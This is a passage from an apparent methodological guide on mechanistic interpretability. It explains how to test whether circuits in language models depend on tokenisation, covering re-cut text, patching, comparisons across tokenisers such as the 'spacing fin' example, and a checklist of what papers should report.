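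These replies show that models can make sense of re-cut text. If a component still works on such text, that is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on the exact tokens. A component that stops working may depend on them or may only be reacting to unfamiliar input, so a failure calls for further tests. Failures are more ambiguous in base models such as GPT-2 small, which much circuit research uses. In the OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, most of the ability to respond sensibly to re-cut text came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

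#### Running the test on a circuit

Most of the work on re-cut text measures accuracy, so a circuit study has to adapt the method. For a multiple-choice circuit, a cautious version would have five steps:

1. Keep the labels and the end of the prompt in their canonical tokens, and re-cut only the question and the option texts. The measured token and the copied label then stay the same.
2. Cut the clean and corrupted prompts in the same places, so that their positions match.
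3. Begin by splitting a few tokens and use several random cuts, because a single cut may be unrepresentative. Ghosh and Jyothi averaged over five.
4. Measure accuracy and the share of probability on the scored tokens before patching anything.
5. Compare effects by role, such as the last token of the right option, its label and the final position, since the position numbers will have changed.

In Chinchilla, the content gatherers should then attend to the last piece of "Oxide", and the correct letter heads should behave as before. New components in the early layers would not count as a failure, because the model has to rebuild the words first. Yang and colleagues found that this happens in different layers in different models.

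Whether patching the component still changes the answer is a better measure than the cosine similarity between residual streams. Busigin and Pinter note that a split word's residual stream could differ from the whole word's and still support the same later computation in a different form, so a low cosine similarity is not enough to fail the test.

### Repeating the study with another tokeniser

Text that has been split into different tokens still uses the vocabulary the model was trained with. A mechanism that developed because of that vocabulary could therefore appear in all of the tests described so far. Detecting this dependence requires a model trained with a different tokeniser.

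*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tokeniser can shape a finding. The researchers studied a transformer with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million parameters. For each head and each predicted token, they calculated a *susceptibility*, which measures whether small weight changes that affect the model's overall performance also affect its prediction of that token. This gave them 16 numbers per token, which they used to draw a two-dimensional map where tokens with similar numbers are close together.

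The researchers call one part of the map the "spacing fin". It consists of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces and line breaks. Tokens further out on the fin tend to have more of these before them, in some cases hundreds. The researchers take this as a sign that the model has learned to distinguish and count spacing tokens, possibly using many heads, but they haven't worked out how.

The researchers used a version of GPT-2's tokeniser with the vocabulary cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000. Many words no longer have a token that includes the preceding space, so the space becomes a separate token. Spaces and line breaks are common in this model's input, and are the most frequent type of token in a dataset of computer code. The researchers say that this partly explains the importance of spaces in their results and probably influenced how prominent the fin is. They call for tests with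 other tokenisers.

Repeating the analysis on three more models with different random starting weights had already produced much the same map. This agreement is good evidence against a chance result, but it cannot rule out an effect of the tokeniser, because all four models learned from the same kind of tokens.

When a finding carries over to a model with another tokeniser, the two models usually differ in many other ways too. In the multiple-choice study by Wiegreffe and colleagues, a few middle layers select the answer in the Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, mainly through attention. These models differ in tokeniser, training data and size, so the result probably holds for more than one tokenisation.

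A failure is harder to interpret for the same reason. It has at least four possible causes:

- The prompt may not suit the new tokeniser, as when Llama-3-8B scored 0.0% on the greater-than task.
- The new model may not be able to do the task in any format.
- It may do the task in another way because of its training data, size or architecture.
- Its tokeniser may have led it to learn a different mechanism.

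Only the last of these shows that the original mechanism depends on the tokenisation. This dependence is hard to establish. For example, the study describes a late switch from the letters A–D to the labels in the prompt in Olmo and Qwen but not in Llama, and the three models differ in too many ways to attribute this to their tokenisers.

The experimenter can rule out the first two causes by inspecting the tokens and measuring accuracy. To separate the other two, the experimenter needs models that differ only in their tokenisers. Baeumel and colleagues trained such models for three-digit addition, and the same approach would suit the spacing fin, since a model with 3 million parameters takes little compute to train. For large models, comparing a model before and after its developers change its tokeniser is a partial substitute. The two versions share most of their training, but the later one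 has usually had some extra training that could also change its circuits.

### What a paper should report

Readers can judge whether a finding depends on the tokenisation only if the paper describes the tokens. The table lists what a paper should state, with the corresponding details from the Chinchilla study.

| Item | What to state | Chinchilla study |
|---|---|---|
| Token strings | One full clean prompt and one full corrupted prompt, with token boundaries, spaces and special markers visible | An example prompt with its token boundaries |
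| Scored tokens | The exact tokens and position, and the rule for choosing variants | "A" to "D" without a space, after "Answer: (" |
| Share captured | Each answer's share on its scored token and their total probability, for clean, corrupted and patched runs | Loss over the whole vocabulary, which limits how much probability other tokens can hold |
| Exclusions | How many inputs each rule removed, and what kind | Six MMLU topics on which the model does well |
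| Tests run | Every test and its result, including failures, with the model's accuracy in each | New separators, no opening sentence, random capitals and numbers |

When the model wrote part of the text, tokenising that text again can produce different tokens from the ones the model generated. Suppose that Llama 3 writes 402 as "4", "0" and "2", and the experimenter saves only the text. When the text is reloaded, the tokeniser returns the single token "402", and any analysis of that position describes a step that did not occur during generation. Saving the token IDs from the original run avoids this.

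A paper should report inputs excluded because of how the tokeniser split them separately from inputs excluded because the model got them wrong. It should also list the tests that the researchers did not run, so that readers don't mistake an untested assumption for one that passed.
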